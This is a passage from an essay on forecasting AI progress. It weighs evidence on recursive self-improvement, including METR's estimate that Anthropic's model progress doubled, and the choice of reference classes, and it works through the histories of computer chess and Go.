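With the highest estimate, the threshold falls below 9%, and the loop would already sustain itself. That estimate may overstate the returns, because research effort has probably more than tripled recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Even so, choosing a different published estimate for one input can reverse the conclusion.

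In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam argues that the loop is much weaker. He calculates that it would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, while Cunningham and colleagues' figures of 9% and 15% imply less than a doubling. Naam still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Noahpinion summarises his reasons: OpenAI's data showed that AI automated only short pieces of research, each gain in capability should speed up research by less than the last, and progress had not yet accelerated. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whom Noahpinion also cites, agree that returns are diminishing but think progress has accelerated, with each unit of improvement costing more than the last.

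Another reason to doubt this view is that AI may be finding only the easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with an apple harvest by picking the low-hanging fruit. If the robot can't reach the higher apples, its early results are a poor guide to how much of the harvest it can eventually do.

METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to speed up the training of a language model. Contestants had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. METR estimated that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work, so the whole speedup would have taken one person nearly three years of full-time work. METR then gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and up to $10,000 each. The Decoder reported that the models made only small contributions. The test was hard for them because people had already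 found the improvements behind the 33-fold speedup. It also measured what AI could add on its own, whereas most AI research at the time combined AI with human direction.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel sees undiscovered easy improvements as a reason to expect AI to speed up its own development. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, he compares AI research to mathematics, where models made rapid progress by tirelessly working through neglected problems. The same could happen in AI research if researchers have missed enough easy improvements, so he and the sceptics disagree mainly about how many remain.

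### The pace of progress at Anthropic

Direct evidence about acceleration comes mostly from inside AI companies. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, and people still supervised the work Claude led.

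Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data to nearly full automation by the end of 2027. But the share of work that Claude leads doesn't measure how quickly models improve. If Claude took over the easiest quarter of the work first, the rest could take much longer to automate, and research could still have to wait for people to do it.

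METR had already criticised Anthropic's evidence in May 2026, when it found that the company's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the report's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and framing, and partly because earlier METR research had shown that people estimate such effects badly. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research would accelerate substantially before AI fully automated it.

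METR later investigated the pace of progress at Anthropic, using internal data and about 15 interviews with staff. Mowshowitz quotes its conclusion that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

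METR's findings weaken Naam's argument that progress had not accelerated. He wrote before they came out, and the acceleration was harder to see from public models. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single step up with Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased models made that interpretation hard to defend.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. According to Noahpinion, it guessed that AI had caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If so, without AI's help Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast. METR also thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, so the 80% is much less certain than the acceleration itself.

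METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, whether in algorithms, data, training or experiments. This is the strongest available reply to the objection about computing power, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR had little confidence in its finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

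People describe the result in very different ways. Woodhouse, in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, writes that if Anthropic's pace has doubled, the company has largely met its own definition of recursive self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues report that the definition in Anthropic's essay requires a technology to have fully automated its own improvement. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, which falls well short of full automation. METR (2026), a note by two researchers on their own paper, explains that they avoided the term "recursive self-improvement" because some people apply it to any feedback at all, and others only to faster-than-exponential or fully autonomous growth.

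A doubled pace also doesn't show that the acceleration will sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a "reproduction number" for AI research, which compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. Above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of models. AI could pass that point before anyone noticed an acceleration, and could also improve very quickly without reaching it. A company that gave all its researchers a useful coding assistant might double its pace once and then slow down as ideas got harder to find.

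To tell these cases apart, METR would have to see whether the pace kept rising with each new model while staff and computing power grew no faster than before. One doubling over a single year can't show that. According to the note written for METR, the evidence for the various bottlenecks is not overwhelming, and a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

Forecasters had considered a somewhat larger acceleration unlikely. In a METR study from August 2025, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power (training computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave an 8% chance. METR's later finding concerns a doubling at one company and uses a different measure, so it doesn't settle those forecasts, but it makes them look too low.

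The acceleration may also be limited to certain kinds of work. METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress is more likely to speed up first where computers can check the results, as in programming and mathematics. Finding better algorithms is often that kind of task, so AI could keep speeding up its own development without getting much better at work where success is harder to judge. In that case, coding scores would rise much faster than before without a similar speedup in AI's ability to manage a company.

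## Which past technologies count as comparable

An insurer estimating how long a 60-year-old man will live could use the records of 60-year-olds, of smokers or of marathon runners. If he is all three, each set of records gives a different estimate. The insurer could use only the records of 60-year-old smokers who run marathons, but there may be too few of them for a reliable estimate. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing which group to use the reference class problem.

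AI raises the same problem because it fits several categories. It is a machine, a subject of patents, a product that depends on microchips, and a technology whose own progress has been measured. The table shows what the rates reported by Jones, Singh and colleagues, Smil, and METR would amount to over ten years.

| Reference class or series | Rate | Gain in ten years | What improves |
|---|---|---|---|
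| Early steam engines | 20% a decade | 1.2-fold | probably fuel efficiency |
| Average patent domain | 19% a year | 6- to 7-fold | a different measure in each domain |
| Microchips | doubling every 18 months | 100-fold | number of transistors |
| METR's time horizon | 3.6-fold a year | over 300,000-fold | length of task |

Compounding Smil's figure of 46% a year for chips would give only 44-fold.

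Measures of progress differ in kind between technologies, which is part of why they are hard to compare. Nobody can say whether an engine that burns a sixth less coal for the same work has improved more or less than a model that completes tasks twice as long. Even one technology's progress can look modest or dramatic depending on the measure. For example, a chess program that gains 500 Elo points in ten years has also multiplied its odds against a fixed opponent by 18.

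Even if all four series used the same unit, forecasters would still have to choose which class to use for AI. AI belongs to all four, and more data on engines or chips can't settle that choice.

### Where reference classes work

Psychologists have studied some tasks for which it is easy to choose comparable past cases. *Inside Outside View* describes an experiment in which people who pictured how, where and when they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. People who were only asked for a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before. In another experiment, students finished a piece of work one day before the deadline on average, as they said they had done with similar work in the past.

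In 1993, Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo named two approaches to forecasting. The inside view means thinking through the plan and its obstacles, and the outside view means ignoring those details and using the statistics of similar cases. The outside view works well for students forecasting their assignments because each has finished many similar ones. Nobody has a comparable record of earlier technologies that could do most intellectual work.

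### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson nevertheless took an outside view of advanced AI in *Outside View of Singularity* (2008). His reference class was the few times growth had switched to a much faster steady rate, which he called a new growth mode. He gave the figures in *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum the same year. For foragers, he used population to measure the size of the economy.

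| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 250,000 years | |
| Farming | 900 years | 250-fold |
| Industry | 15 years | 60-fold |

Hanson wrote that if growth sped up by a similar factor again, the world economy would double every week to every month. His own figures give a slower range, from about three weeks (15 years divided by 250) to three months (15 years divided by 60).

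He thought the most likely cause was a machine as capable as a person. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so cheap copies of skilled workers would affect the whole economy, while even a huge improvement in manufacturing would affect only a small part of it. He also noted that the first adopters of each new growth mode had gained a smaller advantage than those of the previous one. He therefore expected only moderate inequality, and did not expect an AI in a basement to take over the world.

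Hanson's reference class is for forecasting economic growth, so it is little help in forecasting the pace of AI capability. He wrote that the economy would speed up once machines could do most mental work as well as people, however long they took to get there, so his argument is compatible with AI needing ten years or a hundred.

There are also very few cases. In *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*, Holtz objected that a later model of this kind rested on just two transitions in all of human history. Two transitions can fit many patterns, and one is that the speed-up shrinks by the same proportion each time. It fell from 250-fold to 60-fold, so on that pattern the next speed-up would be 14-fold and the economy would double about once a year.

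Hanson's timing is just as sensitive to his assumptions. He counted nine doublings in the foraging era, seven in the farming era and ten so far in the industrial era, which suggested that another transition was already overdue. But if farming began 10,000 years ago and the farming population doubled every 900 years, the farming era had about 11 doublings, and the next transition was not overdue. When Hanson used the 16 doublings of an earlier era, in which animal brains grew, he got a date of around 2075.

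Ege Erdil replied to Holtz that any forecast needs some model, and that assuming today's growth rate will last for ever is no better justified. In *Phase Transitions and AGI*, one contributor to the discussion offers a more modest defence, agreeing that past growth alone is a fairly weak reason to expect another transition within a century but treating it as evidence that population and technology drive each other's growth. This matters because AI workers could take the place of population growth. The defence depends on that mechanism and doesn't require history to repeat at regular intervals.

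### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky argued in *The Weak Inside View* (2008) that a forecaster shouldn't extend a trend past a change in its causes. He saw nothing wrong with extending Moore's law from 2008 to 2015, because engineers would keep designing chips much as before. But the pace of Moore's law depends partly on how fast engineers think. If better minds running a million times faster took over the design work, he expected progress to speed up, though he would not say by how much.

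A commenter replied that computers had done more of the design work with each generation of chips, but that the doubling time had not shortened because each generation was also harder to design. The commenter added that people who had planned for progress faster or slower than Moore's law had usually regretted it.

The two sides disagree about returns to research, which determine whether AI's improvement of itself speeds up or fades, but neither side estimated them. The history of chips shows that machines can help with research for decades without speeding it up. But those machines did only part of the work, so the history can't show what would happen if they did all of it. METR's 2026 estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before gives Yudkowsky's side some support that it lacked in 2008. At the time, he could not think of a past case where the two ways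 of forecasting had conflicted, so neither method had a track record.

In *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, from June 2008, Yudkowsky made the more general point that two things can share one property without sharing any other. His example was a researcher who expects a neural network to be intelligent because the brain is also a network of neurons. He compared this to making a voodoo doll. A later reader said the passage had aged poorly, since the leading AI systems are now neural networks. Yudkowsky was right that the resemblance proved nothing, but it was a better clue than he allowed. Another commenter had argued at the time that things that share some properties often have similar causes, so a shared property is some evidence of other similarities until there is evidence of a difference.

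Hanson answered in *Abstraction, Not Analogy* that whether a feature is deep or superficial depends on the purpose of the comparison. A hammer and a mask may have similar colours and textures, which matters to someone choosing something to hang on a wall but not to someone working out how much a hammer adds to the weight of a toolbox. Hanson considered research on innovation and economic growth the right basis for comparing AI with farming and industry, while Yudkowsky preferred to compare how powerfully different processes search for good designs.

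Hanson usefully ties the choice of comparison class to the question being asked. Horses are a reasonable comparison for forecasting how soon buyers will switch to a better machine, but a poor one for forecasting how fast the machine will improve, because breeders did not make engines.

### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky called this kind of argument "reference class tennis", because each side answers the other's class with one of its own. One critic on the forum LessWrong had grouped the idea of an intelligence explosion with all beliefs in the coming of a new world, and gave that class a success rate of zero. Hanson used his growth modes as the reference class. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a class, he would pick the origin of life and the point when human designers began to do what only evolution had done before.

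The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo blamed part of the confusion on vocabulary. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), he listed things that people called an outside view, including extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts and dismissing an idea because it sounded like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20% of uses of the term involved a reference class. One well-known model of AI timelines appeared on both his list of outside views and his list of inside views.

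Kokotajlo worried that people would trust these other methods because reference classes had done well in experiments. He recommended that people drop the term and name the method they are using. A critical reviewer replied that the distinction had often helped him and that misuse is a poor reason to abandon a word. He suggested that people ask each other what they mean instead. Kokotajlo called this proposal very sensible but still preferred his own.

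By his definitions, an analogy is like a reference class but has fewer cases and looser similarities, so Jones's essay on horses and chess is an analogy. METR's forecast is trend extrapolation. Farmer and Lafond's 53 products form a reference class, but it covers costs rather than capabilities. Hanson called his method an outside view, but it uses two or three transitions, which makes it closer to Jones's analogy.

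### Two lessons from flight

Forecasters with opposite views of AI have drawn on the history of flight. In *An Analogy For The State Of AI* (2020), the roboticist Rodney Brooks compares early AI research to balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) to the engine that made aeroplanes possible. He compares human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon, which another century of better aeroplanes would not achieve because rockets work on different principles.

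Kokotajlo's essay "Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI" uses the same history, comparing human-level AI to the first aeroplane. In his account, engine power determined when inventors built the first aeroplane. They succeeded soon after engines became powerful enough for their weight, although nobody fully understood how birds fly. If computing power plays the same role in AI, people could build human-level AI without first understanding the brain.

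Brooks and Kokotajlo both think light, powerful engines made the aeroplane possible. They disagree about whether human-level intelligence corresponds to flying or to reaching the Moon, which facts about aeroplanes can't settle.

Brooks admits that he started with his beliefs and then found an analogy to fit them, but it fits less well than he suggests. People landed on the Moon in 1969, 66 years after the first powered flight. He dates deep learning's breakthrough to about 2010, so the same interval would end around 2076. That was less than six decades away when he wrote, yet he was uneasy with forecasts of two, three or seven decades.

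Brooks would probably reply that AI researchers don't know how far away their goal is. He points out that if Earth had the same density but twice the diameter, gravity would be twice as strong and chemical rockets probably could not get people into orbit. Two hundred years ago, nobody could have said whether such rockets would reach the Moon. But Brooks allows only for late dates, and that kind of ignorance is a reason to allow for early ones too.

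A reader of *Failure By Analogy*, another post from the 2008 dispute, proposed a more modest use for analogies, as a source of ideas to test. Birds fly by flapping their wings, so an inventor could sensibly try flapping wings, provided he then tested them. Kokotajlo's comparison can guide research in this way, because people can check whether AI capability rises with computing power. Brooks's comparison is harder to test because he gives no measure of AI progress that corresponds to altitude, so nobody can tell whether a new model is like a better aeroplane or an early rocket.

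### Longer histories

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that people who disagree about the long-term future of AI mostly disagree about how history works. One of its main examples is the rivalry between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis. Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but he thinks a steeper one always replaces it, so that technology as a whole grows exponentially. Modis thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of one large S-curve for an exponential. Kurzweil took much of his data from Modis, and he says they differ only over when the curve will flatten. Forecasters can therefore agree on which technologies to compare and on the data about them, and still make opposite forecasts.

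Both kinds of curve have produced bad predictions. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams used the growth of coal mining to predict that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72%. Fisher and Severini put American use at about 92% and still rising. Modis had called his figure notional, but he had probably fitted more S-curves than anyone else, and internet use does have a ceiling.

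Asking experts may not avoid the problem. The philosopher Nick Bostrom relied on surveys in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but Fisher and Severini point out that about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the surveys' organizers had run. Those respondents may already have shared Kurzweil's view of history when they were asked for a date.

Fisher and Severini conclude that science can't settle these questions. That seems right for claims about all of human history, but too sweeping for forecasts of a few years, which can be tested. Farmer and Lafond checked thousands of cost forecasts against what happened, and new data could show within a year that METR's trend has failed. Fisher and Severini also write that anyone who expects human-level AI soon must argue that technology will keep progressing exponentially, but a forecaster who extends METR's trend to 2029 only needs that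 trend to last until then.

### Ways to choose a class

Hanson's hammer suggests choosing technologies that share the causes of AI's progress, such as growth in research effort and computing power. That rules out the steam engine and leaves only a few cases, in software such as chess engines and computer vision. Erdil and colleagues' estimates for five kinds of software suggest that progress is fading in some and accelerating in others. A forecaster who matches on causes should also use the relationship between effort and progress instead of the rate of progress.

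Averaging several classes gives very different results depending on the kind of average. The ordinary mean of the four ten-year gains in the table is about 100,000-fold, because METR's figure is far larger than the rest. The geometric mean, which multiplies the four and takes the fourth root, is about 130-fold. The median is about 50-fold. None of these averages has a clear meaning, because each combines fuel efficiency, transistors and hours of work.

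A forecaster can reasonably average probabilities instead, if every class addresses the same question, such as whether an AI system will reliably complete month-long tasks by 2030. The result still depends on the weights. If one class implies a 5% chance and another 60%, the average is 33% with equal weights and 11% if the first class gets nine times the weight of the second. Kokotajlo warns that many people pick such weights by intuition, a practice he says research on forecasting tournaments doesn't support. A forecaster can also shift the average by adding more slow technologies or more fast ones.

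None of the older rates would have been useful for predicting METR's time horizon. In the six years and nine months between GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon would have risen from two seconds to 2.3 seconds at the steam engine's rate, about seven seconds at the average patent domain's and 45 seconds at the rate of Moore's law. It actually rose to 320 minutes, more than 400 times the highest of these. This is weaker evidence against the view that AI should improve like other technologies in general, because METR devised the measure in 2025 and a different one might have grown more slowly. METR's own trend was fitted to this data, so only later models can test it.

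Forecasters could also choose the class before they see what forecast it implies. Yudkowsky warned that reasoning from resemblance is least reliable when the forecaster has a motive and is free to choose the class, and both conditions apply to Brooks's analogy. A fixed rule for including cases removes some of that freedom. For example, Singh and colleagues covered nearly the whole US patent system, so they could not leave out technologies that improved slowly.

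Forecasters can't apply this rule strictly to the famous cases, because they already know that steam engines improved slowly and chips quickly. But they can ask someone who expects the opposite result to add cases to the class, and then publish the forecast with and without the added cases.

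## What the record of computer chess shows

Jones and Amodei both use chess to forecast AI, and its history is the easiest of the older ones to check. Chess programs have had ratings since the 1960s on the same scale as people, and they played several of the champions they later overtook.

### From hand calculation to Deep Blue

Alan Turing wrote a chess-playing procedure that no computer of the time could run, so he worked out its moves by hand. The procedure looked only two moves ahead, and each move took him 15 to 30 minutes, according to *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022). By 1957 Alex Bernstein had a program that could play a full game on an IBM mainframe. Ten years later MacHack became the first program to enter a tournament, where it drew one game and lost four. Prost recounts that it also beat the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who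 said at the time that a ten-year-old could beat the machine.

The speed of progress after that depends on which programs the forecaster counts.

| Record | Period | Elo points per year |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest programs, Prost | mid-1960s to 2011 | about 37 |
| Strongest programs, Thompson and colleagues | 1957–2019 | 38 |
| Swedish rating list | 1984–2006 | 58 |
| Swedish rating list | 2006–2020 | 47 |

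The Swedish association plays programs against one another on standard hardware, so the list mostly tracks what a home computer could do in its early decades. The other two records include machines built specially for chess, which were much stronger than home computers in 1984. A straight line through Prost's figures puts the strongest machine that year at about 2,200, while the top program on the Swedish list had 1,631. Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle, guessed that it played at about 2,300 in that period. Part of the Swedish list's faster rise therefore comes from home computers catching up with special machines.

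IBM's Deep Blue, the most famous of those special machines, could examine 200 million positions a second. It lost a match to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996 and won the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997. The rematch was tied before the last game. At the Swedish list's average rate of improvement, the best home program of 1997 would have been rated about 2,380. Deep Blue, which was roughly as strong as Kasparov, was about eight years ahead of it.

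AI Impacts found no jump larger than ten years' progress, but itused the Swedish list, which leaves out Deep Blue. Including Deep Blue probably wouldn't change the finding, because its jump of eight years is still less than ten, and earlier special-purpose machines had already been closing the gap.

The four-year jump of 2008 came partly from a change in how the association tested. According to Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), quoted by AI Impacts, the association began running some programs on a much faster computer in the same year that a new version of the program Rybka took first place. Two other rating lists also recorded huge jumps when that version appeared, although their hardware had not changed. The average program on the Swedish list gained 120 points at the time, and Grace thought the faster hardware contributed roughly that much. Four years of progress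 at the list's average pace is about 215 points, so the better program accounts for a little under half of the jump.

### A grandmaster in 2000 and in 2010

Match results are another test of Jones's claim that a grandmaster would win 90% of games in 2000 and lose 90% in 2010. Prost lists several matches from around 2000, and AI Impacts gives the final score for 1997.

| Year | Match | Conditions | Human's score |
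|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Kasparov v. Fritz 2 | five minutes for the whole game | 59% |
| 1996 | Kasparov v. Deep Blue | standard | 67% |
| 1997 | Kasparov v. Deep Blue | standard | 42% |
| 2002 | Kramnik v. Deep Fritz | standard | 50% |

None of these scores, which come from matches played by two reigning world champions, is near 90%. However, the matches were short, and changing the result of one game in a six-game match can move the score by up to 17 percentage points.

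Ratings give Jones more support. At the Swedish list's average pace, the top home program would have been rated about 2,560 in 2000. Kasparov, then at his peak of 2,851, would have expected to score 84% against it, but he was the highest-rated player in history up to then. A player rated about 2,500, which Prost gives as the threshold for an ordinary grandmaster, would have expected only 41%. A player would have needed a rating of about 2,940 to expect 90%, and nobody has ever been rated that high.

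The second half of the claim is much better supported. Prost gives the best engine of 2011 a rating of 3,200. Against it, Kasparov at his peak would have been expected to score 12%, and a 2,500-rated grandmaster less than 2%. These figures come from ratings alone, and by then engines earned most of their rating points by playing other engines, so their ratings had become less comparable with human ones. Prost also reports that the French chess federation suspended three players for secretly using engines at the September 2010 Olympiad, a sign of how far players trusted the machines.

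If the ratings are right, a 2,500-rated grandmaster's score against home computers fell from 90% to 10% between about 1992 and 2006. The decline took 13 years rather than Jones's ten, and it started well before 2000.

Programs took far longer to pass the whole range of human players. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, counted about four decades from beating beginners to passing Kasparov. The chart she used dates from before 1993, so its last years were a projection, though a fairly accurate one. AI Impacts later counted 49 years, ending with a home program in 2006, but ending with Deep Blue would give 40. Grace estimated that the same progress in backgammon took about two decades.

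One reader objected that this range is weak evidence about intelligence, because the best players differ from beginners mainly in how much they have practised. People may choose games like chess for competition because practice makes a large difference. If so, AI could cross the range of human ability at an unfamiliar task much faster than it crossed the range of chess players.

Grace also considered the possibility that an AI could overtake people faster than chess programs did if it scaled like a human brain. She put the gain from doubling a chess program's hardware at 30 to 60 rating points, and very roughly estimated that doubling the size of a human brain would add about 300. But the brain estimate depends on a chain of weak correlations and on a figure, taken from a chess book, that she called unjustified.

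### Why exponential computing power gave steady gains

A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and evaluates the positions it reaches. If each side has ten possible moves at every turn, looking four plies ahead produces 10,000 positions and looking six ahead produces a million. Real positions usually offer more than ten moves, but good programs skip many branches that can't affect the decision. If that leaves 5.5 branches per ply, each extra ply takes 5.5 times as much computing, or about two and a half doublings.

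In the late 1970s, Ken Thompson measured how much an extra ply of search improved Belle's play by running 20-game matches between two copies, one searching a ply deeper than the other. The three-ply copy scored 4 points out of 20 against the four-ply copy, a rating gap of about 240 points. The four-ply copy scored 5½ against the five-ply copy, a gap of about 170. Twenty games are too few to tell whether the second gap was really smaller. In a 2005 oral history, Thompson recalled that doubling a machine's speed added about 100 rating points in the early 1980s, and that he had expected a machine searching 12 or 13 plies to compete for the world title.

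Other estimates are lower.

| Estimate | Points per doubling of computing power | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Ken Thompson, early 1980s | 100 | 330 |
| Deep Blue's team, 1990s | 60 | 200 |
| Thompson and colleagues, 1957–2019 | 73 | 242 |
| Grace, 2015 | 30–60 | 100–200 |

The gain also shrinks as a given program gets more computing power. In tests of modern engines, the first doublings from a very low speed add about 300 points each, but after about ten doublings, each adds only about 30. A single engine run on ever faster computers would therefore have produced a flattening curve. The historical record stayed close to a straight line, probably because programmers kept replacing old engines with new ones that made better use of faster machines.

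Thompson and colleagues also found linear gains from exponential increases in computing power outside board games. The error in the US weather agency's three-day temperature forecasts fell by a third of a degree Fahrenheit for each tenfold increase in computing power. The agency's computing power grew by 48% a year between 1972 and 2017, which implies an improvement of about 2.6 degrees. The actual error fell from 5.8 degrees to 3.0. In protein folding, accuracy rose by 6.7 points on a 100-point scale for each tenfold increase, though they measured only five systems.

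A forecaster who knows how ratings depend on computing power can see what would end the trend. Chess programs used 38% more computing power each year. If that growth had slowed to 17% a year, ratings would have risen about half as fast, even with no change in the programmers' skill.

### How much was hardware and how much was software

Thompson and colleagues report that computing power explains 88% of the variation in chess ratings, leaving 12% for everything else, including better algorithms. The 88% figure probably greatly overstates hardware's share. Software improved over the same decades as hardware, so the regression counts some gains from better programs as gains from computing power. They defend a causal interpretation by citing experiments in which engineers ran the same system with more computing power. These experiments show that hardware matters, but its share has to be calculated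 from their own results. Using Grace's range of 30 to 60 points per doubling of computing power, 38% more computing power a year adds 14 to 28 of the 37.6 points that programs gained annually, or between 37% and 74%. Grace's 2013 report also put hardware's share at roughly half, from very noisy data.

In 2020, a researcher called Hippke tried a more direct method. He had Stockfish 8, an engine from 2016, play copies of itself with half as much computing time, then a quarter. This gave him a rating for each speed, and he matched the speeds to those of old computers. He concluded that Stockfish 8 would have played at Kasparov's level on a 486 home computer of 1994, a result that Thompson and colleagues also cite. With software from two decades later, a cheap computer could have matched Deep Blue three years before IBM's match.

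Hippke's result and the Swedish list together allow a rough division of the gain between software and hardware. The best home program of 1994 had a rating of about 2,210, assuming steady progress. Replacing it with Stockfish 8 on the same computer would have added about 640 points, and moving Stockfish 8 to a computer of 2020 another 550. Software then accounts for 54% of the gain. Matches between versions of one engine tend to exaggerate the gaps between them, so Hippke may have underestimated the slowed-down Stockfish, and software's true share may be higher.

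### Why the direction of comparison matters

Christiano, the alignment researcher who bet on smooth progress, wanted to know how easily people can improve software, since AI might one day do that work. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* he offered up to $10,000 for a careful version of Hippke's experiment, run in both directions. One test would measure how little computing power a new engine needs to beat an old engine running on its original hardware. The other would measure how much computing power an old engine needs to compete with a new engine running on modern hardware.

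He expected different answers because programmers design engines for the computers they have. An engine from the 1990s may waste most of the extra power of a modern machine, while a modern engine may rely on techniques that help only at high speed. For illustration, he supposed that the new engine might win with 1% of the old hardware, while the old engine might need 10,000 times the new hardware. Software progress would then equal a factor of 100 by the first comparison and 10,000 by the second.

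The same thing happens with ratings. Suppose tests of two engines on two computers gave these results:

| | Old computer | New computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old engine | 2,500 | 2,700 |
| New engine | 3,000 | 3,400 |

Replacing the engine first adds 500 points, and the new computer then adds 400, so software accounts for 56% of the gain. Replacing the computer first adds only 200, and the new engine then adds 700, which raises software's share to 78%. Both calculations are correct. They differ because part of the gain appears only when the new engine runs on the new computer, and each calculation counts that part toward whichever change came second.

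Christiano's first test is the more useful one for forecasting what happens when AI systems write better software, because it excludes the gain from adapting to bigger machines. He noted that it may still understate software progress, since programmers stopped optimizing for slow computers.

Hippke guessed that software had produced about 70% of the gains over the previous 25 years. His evidence was that Stockfish had gained 700 points from software in about eight years, while a 400-fold increase in computing power over that time would have added 375. He probably meant a 40-fold increase, which is what Moore's law gives in eight years and adds about 375 points at his rate of 70 per doubling. A 400-fold increase would add about 600. With that correction, the software share is 65%, and he acknowledged that Stockfish had improved unusually fast.

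Neural networks make it even harder to separate software progress from hardware progress. A reader pointed out that the Go program KataGo, running on one processor core and looking at a single line of play per move, reaches a strong amateur level that older programs can't reach even on large computing clusters. Although KataGo needs little hardware to play at this level, developers first had to train its network, which nobody could have done on the computers of 20 years earlier. Christiano wanted to exclude knowledge that came from large computers, but that would exclude much of what makes a modern engine strong.

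### What forecasters expected

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. He had only a few early programs and a belief that they would improve quickly, with no series of ratings to extrapolate from. Programs starting at beginner level, about 800 rating points, would have had to gain about 200 points a year to reach Kasparov's strength in a decade, more than five times their actual pace.

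David Levy, a Scottish chess master, bet in 1968 that no program would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won. Thompson and colleagues quote his later recollection that until 1977 no program was good enough to be worth playing. With hindsight, his bet was very safe. At 37 points a year from MacHack's 1,500, the best program of 1978 would have been rated near 2,000, about 400 points below an international master. At the same rate, programs would have reached 2,400 in about 1989, the year Levy lost a match to the program Deep Thought. His bet covered only the decade to 1978, so winning it had no bearing on what would happen later.

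Russell and Norvig's extrapolation in 1995 was the most precise of these forecasts. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call it an exception among attempts to forecast AI. It drew on a long record, and computing power, the main cause of the trend, was still growing. The programs were already nearly as strong as Kasparov, so the trend only had to continue for two more years. Over so short a time, a 20% error in the slope would barely have changed the predicted date, but it would have shifted a forecast made in 1965 by several years.

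They were also a little lucky. A forecaster who had extended the trend in the Swedish list's ratings of home computers from 1984 would have expected a program to reach Kasparov's rating in about 2005. A computer beat him in 1997 because IBM paid for a special machine and kept improving it after it lost in 1996. A forecaster could use the trend to estimate roughly when such a machine would be possible, but not whether a company would build one.

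Deep Blue's engineers used the estimate of 200 points per tenfold increase in speed to work out how much faster their hardware had to be. Ken Thompson had used a similar method for his forecast of 12 or 13 plies. Both relied on measurements of how chess machines had improved, which Simon lacked.

### Go before and after AlphaGo

In 1997, shortly after Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat people at Go. After one move by each player, there are 400 possible positions in chess and about 130,000 in Go, and the gap widens with each further move. Hut's reasoning was sound for programs that relied on searching deeper.

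Programmers instead found better ways to choose which moves to examine and to judge the resulting positions. In 2006 a new search method that sampled continuations at random brought Go programs to advanced amateur level on a small board. In January 2015, Grace described Go programs as not yet superhuman but "getting close". Later that year AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that used neural networks, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. In 2016, 19 years after Hut's forecast, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, 4–1.

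Measured ratings would have misled forecasters much less than Hut's argument did, as Grace's comment shows, but forecasters who used them would still have misjudged the last stage. Thompson and colleagues found that Go programs gained an average of 84 Elo points a year from the 1970s on. In their data, AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo, has a rating of 5,135, while the human champion Shin Jinseo has 3,800. At the average pace, programs would have needed 16 years to go from his level to AlphaGo Zero's, but they took about two. Ratings so far above any human opponent are uncertain, but even half that gap would have taken eight years at the average pace.

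Computing power also explains only 49% of the variation in the Go record, compared with 88% in chess. But Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used about 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue, so a developer with AlphaGo's methods in 1997 couldn't have run them. A forecaster in 2014 could have known that computing power was growing quickly, but not that a new method was about to make much better use of it.

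### How well language models play

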